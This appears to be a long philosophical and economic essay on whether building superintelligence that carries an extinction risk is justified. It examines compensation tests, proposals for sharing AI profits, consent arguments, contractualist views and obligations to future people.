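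Citizens of countries that gain little also want international rules. In the seven-country experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg see the same pattern in trade and environmental policy, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position.

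A coalition of "middle powers", which some have proposed, would give such countries bargaining power as well as a say. Its members could agree not to build superintelligence themselves, share evidence about its dangers and threaten the leading countries with trade restrictions. The threatened penalty would have to be very large to work. At a 20% risk, each person in the leading country expects to gain 14 units, so the penalty would have to take away more than a quarter of what their lives are now worth. A leading country that expects AI to make it overwhelmingly powerful might also doubt that anyone could punish it afterwards.

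Withholding supplies would be more effective, because it could stop the project before it succeeded. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need.

The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging. A few states have exposed the rest of the world to the danger of nuclear war for decades. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The countries that voted for it had little that the nuclear powers needed. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea do have something that AI companies need, but they earn a great deal by selling it and rely on the United States for their defence. They would therefore probably accept more risk than E's country, which has the strongest reason to object but nothing it could withhold from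 AI companies.

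## Whether the winners could compensate the losers

At a 20% risk, E is the only one of the five people who would refuse the AI project, and the others gain far more than E loses, so they could try to pay E to accept it. In economics, a change passes the Pareto test if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off, in their own judgment. It passes the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, if the winners could pay the losers enough to accept it and still gain.

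| Person | Value without AI | Expected value at a 20% risk | Could spare after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 48 | 22.5 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 6.25 |
| D | 60 | 64 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 41.6 | needs 10.5 more |

The project fails the Pareto test because it leaves E worse off. E's life is worth 50 without the project, and the chance of success is 80%, so E would need a life worth 62.5 after success to break even. That is 10.5 more than E would have after success without compensation. A would break even with a life worth 10 after success, and so could give up 30. Together, A and the other three people could give up 63.75, about six times what E needs, so the project passes the compensation test.

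A person can spare v1 − v0/(1 − p) after success, or needs to receive that amount if it is negative. If value can move freely between people, the winners can compensate the losers as long as these amounts add up to at least zero. This requires (1 − p) × 282 to be at least 183, which is also the utilitarian condition, so the limit is again 35.1%. Without compensation, the limit under the Pareto test is only 3.8%.

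At a 35% risk, a utilitarian would go ahead and leave C, D and E worse off. If the winners, A and B, actually compensated them in full, those three would lose nothing, and A and B would give up nearly all their gains.

But people can't transfer value that freely. Most of A's gain is extra decades of life, which A can't give to E. If A paid nothing, the others could compensate one another only up to a risk of 27.7%. If everyone could pay but half of each payment were lost in transfer, the limit would be 29.2%.

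### Payments that nobody makes

The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the compensation test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose Ann has two loaves of bread and Bob has one jar of jam, and a project would leave Ann with one loaf and Bob with two jars. Both would rather have one of each than two of the same. After the project, Bob could give Ann a jar, so that she has bread and jam, which she prefers to two loaves. Bob would still have one jar, so the project passes the test. But reversing the project passes too. Ann would have two loaves again and could give one to Bob, who prefers bread and jam to two jars.

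Scitovsky therefore wanted to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The two can't both pass if value comes in units that can be moved freely between people, because the total is higher either with the change or without it. They can both pass when a project changes which goods people have, as AI surely would.

A simpler objection is that the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. At a 20% risk the project passes even if E never receives anything. Hicks hoped that if a society applied the test to all its decisions, nearly everyone would gain in the long run, because the losers from one project would gain from another. That is a fair defence of the test for roads and tariffs, but after a catastrophe there would be no later projects for E to gain from.

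### How much money it would take

In practice, people would have to pay one another mostly in money, which does less good the more of it someone has. Take a person at c/c0 = 4, whose income is four times the level at which life is no better than death, and who gains nothing else from AI. With logarithmic utility, an income x times as high offsets a risk p if

(1 − p) × ln(4x) = ln 4, so x = 4^(p/(1 − p))

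With the utility function 1 − c0/c (γ = 2), this person's life is worth 0.75 now and can never be worth more than 1, so no sum of money can offset a risk above 25%.

| Risk | Income needed with logarithmic utility | Income needed with 1 − c0/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% more | 3.1% more |
| 10% | 17% more | 50% more |
| 20% | 41% more | 4 times as much |
| 24% | 55% more | 19 times as much |
| 50% | 4 times as much | no sum is enough |

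With logarithmic utility and Jones's figures, an average American would need about $2,500 more a year to accept a 1% risk and $38,000 more to accept 10%. If the same utility function held for someone living on $1,000 a year, which is doubtful, that person would accept the 10% risk for about $290 more a year. A scheme that paid everyone just enough to accept that risk would therefore pay the American about 130 times as much. This is one reason Broome (2024), in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*, wants governments to apply distributional weights to what people are willing to pay.

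The amount also depends on whether we ask people what they would pay to avoid a risk (willingness to pay) or what they would want for bearing it (willingness to accept). Assuming logarithmic utility, both are about 1.4% of income for the person in the table when the risk is 1%. For a 50% risk, the person would pay at most half their income but would want an extra three times their income. The amounts differ so much because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for.

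With large risks, the result can depend on who has the right to decide. Suppose this person earns $20,000 a year, and a company expects a project with a 50% risk to earn it $50,000 a year per person if it succeeds. If people have a right to safety, the company would have to offer each of them $60,000 a year, which is more than it would earn. If the company has a right to go ahead, it would want about $25,000 a year to stop, and people would pay at most $10,000. So the project is stopped in one case and goes ahead in the other, with the same people and the same risk. (This ignores the value that the company's owners put on their own lives.)

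The gap also appears when little is at stake. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), people who had just received a coffee mug asked about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one.

### Names in a sealed box

Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, objects to using small risks to put a price on deaths. No sum can compensate someone for dying, because they won't be alive to use the money. A project that is sure to kill someone therefore fails the compensation test, however much good it does. Economists, following Ezra Mishan, avoided this result by pricing the risk instead of the death. Usually nobody knows in advance who will die, and people will accept a modest sum to take a small risk of being the one who does.

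Broome thinks this method takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance about who will die. Suppose a computer has put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone accepts a small payment and the project passes. If someone opened it, the people named inside would refuse any sum. Under this method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people also ranks above one that kills a single known person. And if people treat a one-in-ten-million chance of death as no chance at all, a country of 50 million could kill five of its people at random and count the cost as zero.

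Broome does not conclude that life is infinitely valuable or that every project that kills someone is wrong. Roses can't compensate anyone for a major loss either, but that shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. In a later lecture, *How to value a person’s life*, Broome adds that the value of a risk should be proportional to its probability, but the required compensation isn't. In the table above, with logarithmic utility, a 50% risk takes more than 200 times as much extra income to offset as a 1% risk, though it is only 50 times as high.

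The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied in 1979 that the only test of whether a project benefits everyone is whether everyone agrees to it. People always agree to things without knowing how they will turn out. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire would have kept the money if they had known, but nobody cheated them. Gould and Thaler find a similar conflict in health care, where a society's preferences about saving lives change once its members know who is sick, even if they always knew how many would be.

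Broome's argument is also weaker for extinction than for ordinary projects, because it assumes that someone is sure to die. With a 10% risk of extinction that everyone shares, the box has a 90% chance of being empty and a 10% chance of containing everyone's name, so the government wouldn't be sacrificing a few unknown people for the benefit of the rest. But the point about tiny probabilities still holds. If people ignored a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction, a company could impose it without paying anyone, even though the expected death toll would be 800.

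### Paying before or after

The winners have to compensate the losers either before anyone takes the risk or out of the gains if the project succeeds, because nobody would be left to pay after a catastrophe.

A bet from 2017 shows how paying in advance can work. The economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the world would not end by 2030. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by then. In the five-person example, E would accept 8.4 units in advance instead of 10.5 after success, because E would have them whatever happened. But A, the biggest winner, can't pay much in advance. A expects to gain 24 units at a 20% risk but has only 8 today.

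Paying out of the gains avoids this problem but requires E to trust a promise. Once the project has succeeded, the others no longer need E's agreement, and whoever controls the AI may be too powerful for anyone to sue. If E thinks there is a 50% chance that the others will pay, they have to promise 21 units instead of 10.5. If E puts the chance below about one in six, even a promise of all 63.75 units is not enough.

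The winners could also spend the money on making AI safer. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and use the revenue for safety research. If the research reduced the risk from 20% to 3.8%, E would need no compensation.

### Nozick on risk and prohibition

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considers three ways a society could treat actions that might violate someone's rights: forbid them, allow them if those responsible compensate anyone they actually harm, or allow them if those responsible compensate everyone they put at risk. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, which rules out the second option, so a society would have to forbid the AI project or make the companies pay everyone exposed to the risk.

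Nozick sees problems with letting people do prohibited things as long as they pay compensation. Some dangers frighten people even when they know they will be compensated. And a company that pays people just enough to leave them no worse off keeps the whole benefit. At a 20% risk, E would receive 10.5 units and the others would keep the remaining 53.25. If they needed E's agreement, E could demand much more.

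Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer may owe compensation to those the ban disadvantages. For example, if the law stops a person with epilepsy from driving, the people it protects might owe that person the extra cost of other transport. Nozick limits the principle to activities that are common and important in people's lives, deliberately excluding playing Russian roulette on other people and using an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process.

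Building superintelligence is much more like the manufacturing process than like driving, so a government could probably ban it without owing the companies anything. A's case is harder, because a ban might shorten A's life by decades. But the ban would not single A out, since it would deny everyone the same treatments, so A probably has no claim under the principle as Nozick words it. That seems harsh when the others would be able to help. At a 40% risk, A and B would lose 22 units under a ban while C, D and E would gain 35.8, and all five would be alive to pay or receive compensation.

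### What companies and politicians have offered

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by O'Keefe and colleagues, is one of the best-known proposals for sharing the gains from AI. An AI company would voluntarily commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm the technology does. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that the clause is a "bullet-proof solution".

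The most ambitious American proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would make companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

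A public stake has support elsewhere too. Vice President Vance says that President Trump wants Americans to have one, but prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for the president's plan existed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

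Some companies have promised to give away shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved, and might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people. In November, Elon Musk promised every American child two shares in SpaceX, one from the company and one from himself. Berkowitz's *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (2026) values the gift at about $18.35 billion, or roughly $255 for each of 72 million children. Sinkewicz's *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* (2026) describes the promise as limited to children with an active Trump Account, a type of savings account that the government launched in July.

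| Proposal | Who would benefit | How much | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Humanity broadly | Part of any extremely large profits | Companies can decline to sign |
| Sanders bill | People in the United States | Over $1,000 a year each | Congress has to pass it, then approve the payments |
| Anthropic's fund | Not yet decided | 5% of shares, with more at the board's discretion | Stockholders had to approve it, and the company owns the fund |
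| SpaceX shares | American children | About $255 each | Musk has given no date |

As compensation for the risk of extinction, these sums are small. An extra $1,000 a year would offset a risk of about 0.4% for an average American, whether γ is 1 or 2. If we value a child's life at Jones's $10 million, two SpaceX shares would offset a risk of about one in 39,000. (The recipients might gain from AI in other ways, which would raise the risk they would accept.)

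The Sanders bill might not deliver even the $1,000. Congress would have to approve the payments, and no payment could require the fund to sell its shares. The money would so have to come mostly from dividends, and the large technology companies that pay dividends pay out far less than 5% of their value a year.

E would probably receive nothing, except perhaps under the windfall clause, because the other proposals mainly benefit Americans or don't specify who would receive the money. If the Sanders fund divided its yearly payout of $350 billion among all eight billion people who face the risk, each would get about $44. That could still matter to someone living on $1,000 a year, but offsetting a 10% risk would take $290, so $44 would offset only a much smaller risk.

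The proposals have other purposes. *Democratising AI* (2023) justifies sharing profits as a way to ease job losses, narrow the gap between leading and lagging countries, and reward the human work that AI systems learn from. The Sanders bill says that AI companies have essentially stolen that work. If the companies owe people money for their work or their lost jobs, that money can't also compensate them for a risk of death.

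Gifts of shares can also change how people feel about the risk. *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who hopes AI companies will give American children "a vested interest in their success" and thinks this would improve public opinion of AI. Children can't sell donated shares for at least five years, so their families would lose money if the government stopped a dangerous project during that time. The sums are probably too small to change many minds now. A much larger stake would be better compensation, but it would also give people a stronger reason to oppose a pause.

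The Sanders bill is meant to deal with this conflict by giving the public control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the government's half of the shares and appoint company directors. One of the commission's goals would be public safety, which the directors it appointed could put before profit. But the president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by leaders of Congress, so people in other countries would have no say in the choice.

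## Consent to a risk no one can escape

At a 20% risk, the other four people in the five-person example could pay E enough to make up for the danger. But they might not pay, or E might refuse whatever they offer. Many critics of AI companies think that nobody may go ahead over such a refusal, and that the companies are already doing wrong because they haven't asked. Their argument has three premises:

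- It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people without their consent.
- AI developers are imposing such a risk on everyone.
- Almost nobody has consented to it.

If all three are true, the developers are acting wrongly, however large the benefits of AI may be.

### Who makes the argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the consent argument most directly. Yampolskiy (2013) compared dangerous AI research with human cloning and certain medical experiments, which the law bans or restricts because of what they could do to their subjects. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, by the blogger shanzson, describes a 2025 interview in which Yampolskiy went further. The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, said he would not take a drink that carried a 1% chance of death, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy answered that AI is worse because everyone would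 die, so the choice doesn't belong to the person who would drink. He added that people can't consent to something they don't understand, and nobody understands these systems, so "this experiment can never be run ethically". On this view, waiting for consent is pointless, and in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence instead of a pause.

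In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with every human being. Russell doesn't mention consent there, but his complaint makes most sense if people have a right that their governments should protect.

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity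 if this is OK." *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) makes the same accusation. A 2026 campaign, *Do not accept*, sets out the dangers of AI like the terms of a software licence and tells readers they don't have to agree to them.

These critics differ on how many people must agree. "Buy-in" could mean the support of a large majority, while Yampolskiy's comparison with medical experiments implies that everyone must agree, which he says no one can do.

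People can consent to a risk that nobody fully understands. The first people to take a new drug agree to it although nobody knows what it will do to them, and their consent is valid if the researchers explain what they know and what they don't. People could also understand an honest statement that AI might kill everyone for reasons its makers can't predict. But volunteers in a drug trial can refuse to join or leave halfway through. The comparison with medical experiments therefore supports the objection that people can't refuse the risk from AI much more strongly than the objection that they can't understand it.

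### Do developers impose the risk?

A company that builds a dangerous AI shares responsibility for the risk, even if its rivals would have built the same AI anyway. Similarly, if five people push a car off a bridge when any four could have done it, all five share the blame for what happens to the people below.

It is harder to deny that almost nobody has consented to the risk. A, B, C and D would all accept a 20% risk, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it. A surgeon who operates without asking the patient does something wrong even if the patient would have said yes, though it is worse if the patient would have said no.

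In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies with a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver, unlike the companies, at least asks. Häggström also describes a real precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though they couldn't settle the question completely. The test went ahead, and the public couldn't object because the project was secret.

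### The paralysis problem

A ban on imposing risks without consent would forbid much of ordinary life. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and every airliner could fall on the people below it, but nobody asks those people for consent. If each of them had a veto, no one could drive or fly. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Defenders of the consent argument can reply that it covers only serious risks. Cars kill roughly a quarter of a million pedestrians a year worldwide, so the average person's yearly risk of dying this way is about one in 30,000. A 1% risk of an AI catastrophe equals about 300 years of that risk. A threshold between these two risks would allow cars and still rule out AI on most published estimates.

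The threshold is hard to set. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he would not forbid such a risk on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions in other cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's acceptable risk their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

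A threshold also needs a justification. If drivers don't need a pedestrian's consent to a risk of one in 30,000, something other than consent must make driving permissible, and the same justification might make larger risks permissible too.

### Tacit and hypothetical consent

One candidate is tacit consent, which people give through their actions. John Locke argued in 1689 that even someone travelling on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, even though someone carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Staying counts as agreement only if a person could leave without unreasonable hardship.

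Tacit consent might cover the risks to an air passenger, and perhaps to a pedestrian who chooses to walk along a busy road. It can't cover the risk of extinction, because E has nowhere to go to avoid an AI catastrophe. Even Hume's sailor could leave his ship by jumping overboard.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone asked them. Surgeons rely on it when an unconscious patient needs an urgent operation, because they can't ask the patient. Governments could ask most of the people who face the risk from AI, so they can't justify relying on hypothetical consent in the same way.

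Even as a guess, hypothetical consent doesn't help with E, who would say no to a 20% risk. A defender could ask what E would accept if E didn't know which of the five people they were. That is the position of Harsanyi's observer, and it leads back to the utilitarian limit of 35.1%, which E has not agreed to. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to hypothetical contracts in general. An imaginary agreement can't bind anyone, so the justification has to come from the reasons for thinking the agreement would be good.

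### Consent through governments

Elected governments approve many risks that some voters oppose, such as those of a nuclear power station, and those voters have to live with them. Häggström wants something similar for AI, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In a later essay, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, "which even I might say is a bit much", and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

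This would be a large improvement on letting a few companies decide, but it isn't consent in the medical sense. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), who thinks "informed consent" is the wrong term for any arrangement that individuals can't opt out of. Four of the five people in the example would approve a 20% risk, and that majority would override E as completely as a company would.

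People who lose a vote usually have reasons to accept the result. They can campaign to reverse it, and they may be on the winning side next time. Neither reason applies if the majority's decision kills everyone. Both also apply only to people who had a vote, so they give E no reason to accept the result of an election in the leading country. A world vote would include E, and most voters might well agree with E. In the earlier model where 90% of humanity lives in countries that gain little, nine in ten people would refuse a 20% risk.

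Nobody has ever held a world vote, but people can be consulted on a smaller scale. Häggström thinks the closest parallel to AI may be geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2021, Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight over northern Sweden that would only have tested equipment for such an experiment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, had complained that nobody consulted them. The flight posed almost no danger, so the researchers held themselves to a far stricter standard than AI companies do.

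### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own answer to the paralysis problem, published in 2003, doesn't require consent. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

This explains why driving is permissible. A pedestrian faces some danger from other people's cars, but may drive too, and in any case depends on ambulances and deliveries. The pedestrian is better off in a society with cars than without them. A factory that poisons a village to benefit a distant city fails the test, even if the city gains more than the village loses.

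A 20% risk from AI benefits A, B, C and D but leaves E worse off, so the rule forbids it unless E is compensated. Fairness may even require a limit below E's 3.8%. At a 3% risk, E gains 0.4 units and A gains 30.8, and E could reasonably ask why people who bear the same danger should receive such different rewards.

A one-in-five chance of killing everyone is far worse than the other risks that E may benefit from at other people's expense, such as those from coal burned in E's country. This difference counts against the argument, which a defender of the project could make, that E should look at the whole system of risks and not just at AI.

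Hansson's rule seems the most useful of these replacements, because it protects E without giving every person a veto. But it leaves open who decides what counts as an advantage. If officials decide, they could tell the Australians who refused a 1% risk in exchange for 20 more years of life that refusing was a mistake and that they would gain from accepting. If people decide for themselves, anyone who sincerely refuses can veto the project.

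### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists try to decide which refusals should count. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternative.

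Objections from different people don't add up. In Scanlon's example, an accident at a television station has trapped a technician, who is getting painful electric shocks. To free the technician, rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, because no single viewer's disappointment is as bad as the technician's pain.

Contractualists disagree about how to measure an objection to a risk. Johann Frick (2015) illustrates the problem with a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a limp. Another would leave a child unharmed if it worked, but each child would have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of dying because it didn't.

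Frick judges the choice ex ante, by each child's prospects before the outcome is known. If the small risk of death is better for every child than the certainty of a limp, we can justify the second vaccine to each of them. Rahul Kumar (2015) also defends an ex ante view. He argues that whether a decision wrongs people depends on how it treats those it exposes to risk, not on who is later harmed.

Critics judge ex post, by how people actually fare. About 1,000 children will die because the second vaccine fails, and each loses far more than a child with a limp. Sophia Reibetanz (1998) argued that if we know a principle will harm somebody, that person's objection counts in full, even though we can't yet say who it is. In his book, Scanlon also refused to discount objections just because the harm was unlikely, although he later moved towards the ex ante view.

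In the five-person example, A has the strongest objection to refusing the project. At a 20% risk, the two views compare A and E like this:

| How we measure objections | A's, if the project stops | E's, if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 24 | 8.4 |
| Ex post, at full weight | 32 | 50 |
| Ex post, reduced by the chance that anyone suffers the loss | 25.6 | 10 |

Before the outcome is known, A stands to lose more from stopping the project than E does from going ahead with it, and A is already much worse off. If only the size of the loss matters, E can't reasonably reject the project at any risk below 37%.

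If E's possible death counts at full weight, it outweighs A's lost decades. But it would still outweigh them if the risk were one in a billion, which brings back the paralysis problem. Scanlon responds by asking for reasonable precautions, since a principle that forbade every dangerous activity would confine everyone too much. Companies could meet that standard for cranes and cars, where people broadly know which precautions work, but they can't yet show that they meet it for superintelligence.

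Reibetanz's argument gives full weight only to harm that we know will happen to somebody, and at a 20% risk of extinction there is an 80% chance that nobody dies. If we multiply each objection by the chance that anyone suffers the loss, D, who has 60 units to lose, has an objection of 12, and A's is again the stronger. The limit is then 35%, close to the ex ante limit. The dispute between the two views matters much less for extinction than for vaccines, because in a catastrophe that kills everyone, the chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that E does.

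If the 20% risk struck each of eight billion people independently, we would know that many people like E would die, and the ex post view would forbid the project. It would be strange if a company could overcome that objection by changing the risk so that it would kill either everyone or no one.

On both views, the number of people affected also makes no difference. With one person like A and a million like E, the ex ante comparison is still 24 against 8.4, although the million would lose 8.4 million units in total.

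E has a better argument than the table suggests, because a principle has to be compared with every alternative, including one that allows the project only if the people who gain from it compensate E. They could easily afford to, and none of them has an objection to paying that is nearly as strong as E's objection to getting nothing. So even if E can't reasonably reject the project itself, E can reasonably reject a principle that allows it without compensation.

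Frick also requires that we be able to justify each step to everyone when we take it. Drawing lots to choose children for a lethal experiment could improve every child's prospects beforehand, if the experiment led to a vaccine. But it fails Frick's requirement, because someone would then have to force the experiment on a child who had already drawn the losing lot. For AI, the requirement means that permission to train a system doesn't include permission to launch it. If tests showed that the risk was really 50%, E would lose 24 units from launching and A would gain only 12, so E could reject the launch.

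### People who never agreed to wait

The strongest reply to the consent argument is that A hasn't consented to delay either. Bostrom makes the underlying point by reversing the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". If it is wrong to let people die without their consent, then stopping the project wrongs A and going ahead wrongs E, so no decision would be permissible.

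The usual answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, rescuers drive past a person in danger to save five others from drowning. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. In both cases one dies and five live, but most people think only the first is permissible. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe kills E, its developers have killed E, whereas no company has killed A if A dies of old age.

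How much this matters depends on how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to provide an equal benefit. At a 20% risk, the five people can expect to lose 36.6 units in total from a catastrophe and to gain 79.2 from success. A government would refuse if it considered causing harm more than about 2.2 times as bad. Consent can make a large difference even when it isn't unanimous. If A, B, C and D had actually agreed to the risk, there would be no reason to give their possible deaths extra weight, and the government would refuse only if it counted E's possible loss at more than 5.3 times its size.

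But the distinction doesn't give E a veto over every risk, because A's need can justify a small risk more easily than a large one. Almost everyone accepts that an ambulance speeding to a patient puts pedestrians in slightly more danger without asking them, but nobody would accept an ambulance with a one-in-five chance of killing the whole town.

A government ban raises a further difficulty, because stopping a company is more than failing to help. Jeff McMahan (1993) describes a person who jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. An enemy pulls the net away, and the person dies. The enemy has killed the person, although the fire created the danger. A could say that a ban on AI similarly takes away help that someone else was offering.

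But this net is dangerous to other people. Police may stop a rescuer from driving through a crowd, even if the person waiting for help then dies, because that person had no right to a rescue that endangered the crowd. A ban is similar if A has no right to a cure that puts E's life at risk. The two sides disagree about whether A has such a right, so the difference between killing and letting die can't settle the matter alone. It does shift the burden of justification onto those who want to go ahead, and a 20% risk needs a strong justification.

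Bostrom also has a reply based on E's own safety. Without superintelligence, humanity would still face other threats to its survival, and he expects these to grow. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly for this reason. If AI protected E from a larger danger, going ahead would be more like vaccinating E without asking than like running E over. That would be paternalistic, but much easier to defend. This defense requires good evidence that the other dangers are larger, and even Aaronson accepts no more than a 2% risk.

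### People who do not exist yet

Nearly a third of the people now alive are children, who can't give valid consent. In medicine, parents usually consent for them, but mainly to treatment that should benefit the child. Parents in E's country could not honestly say that a 20% risk should benefit their child.

People who aren't born yet can't consent either, and nobody has clear authority to consent for them. If their consent were necessary, every decision that affects the future would be wrong, including a decision to delay AI. It would even be wrong to have children, since parents expose every child to a risk of death without asking.

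Extinction is an even stranger case, because future people will exist only if the project succeeds. Most of them may then be glad that it went ahead, and it is hard to see how people who never exist because it failed can have a complaint.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) uses contractualism to assess four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, bring pain or early death to people who exist, and cause them psychological suffering. Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two, because only people who exist at some point can reasonably reject a principle. On this view, humanity would wrong nobody if everyone freely decided to have no more children.

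That makes little difference to the case against AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would kill people who want to live. The case depends on whether those people could have objected to a principle that allowed the killing, not on whether anyone would be left to complain afterwards. The same is true of murder, since the victim can't complain either.

It matters more when everyone alive agrees. At a risk of 3%, all five people would go ahead, so nobody alive would have a complaint about the level of risk. A contractualist who follows Finneron-Burns couldn't object on behalf of the billions who might never be born.

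Several philosophers find this hard to accept. S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek (2019) reply that existing can be good for a person even if it isn't better for them than never existing, an idea they take from Parfit. Possible people might then have a claim on us, though a weaker one than people who already exist have. In a 2020 paper, they argue that extinction would wrong the dead, many of whom made sacrifices for later generations. Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), agrees with Finneron-Burns that possible people have no claim to be born, but argues that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives us a reason to preserve it.

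Frick's answer seems the most convincing because it doesn't depend on complaints from people who never exist. If Frick is right that humanity's survival matters for its own sake, even the free agreement of all eight billion people alive might not justify risking it.
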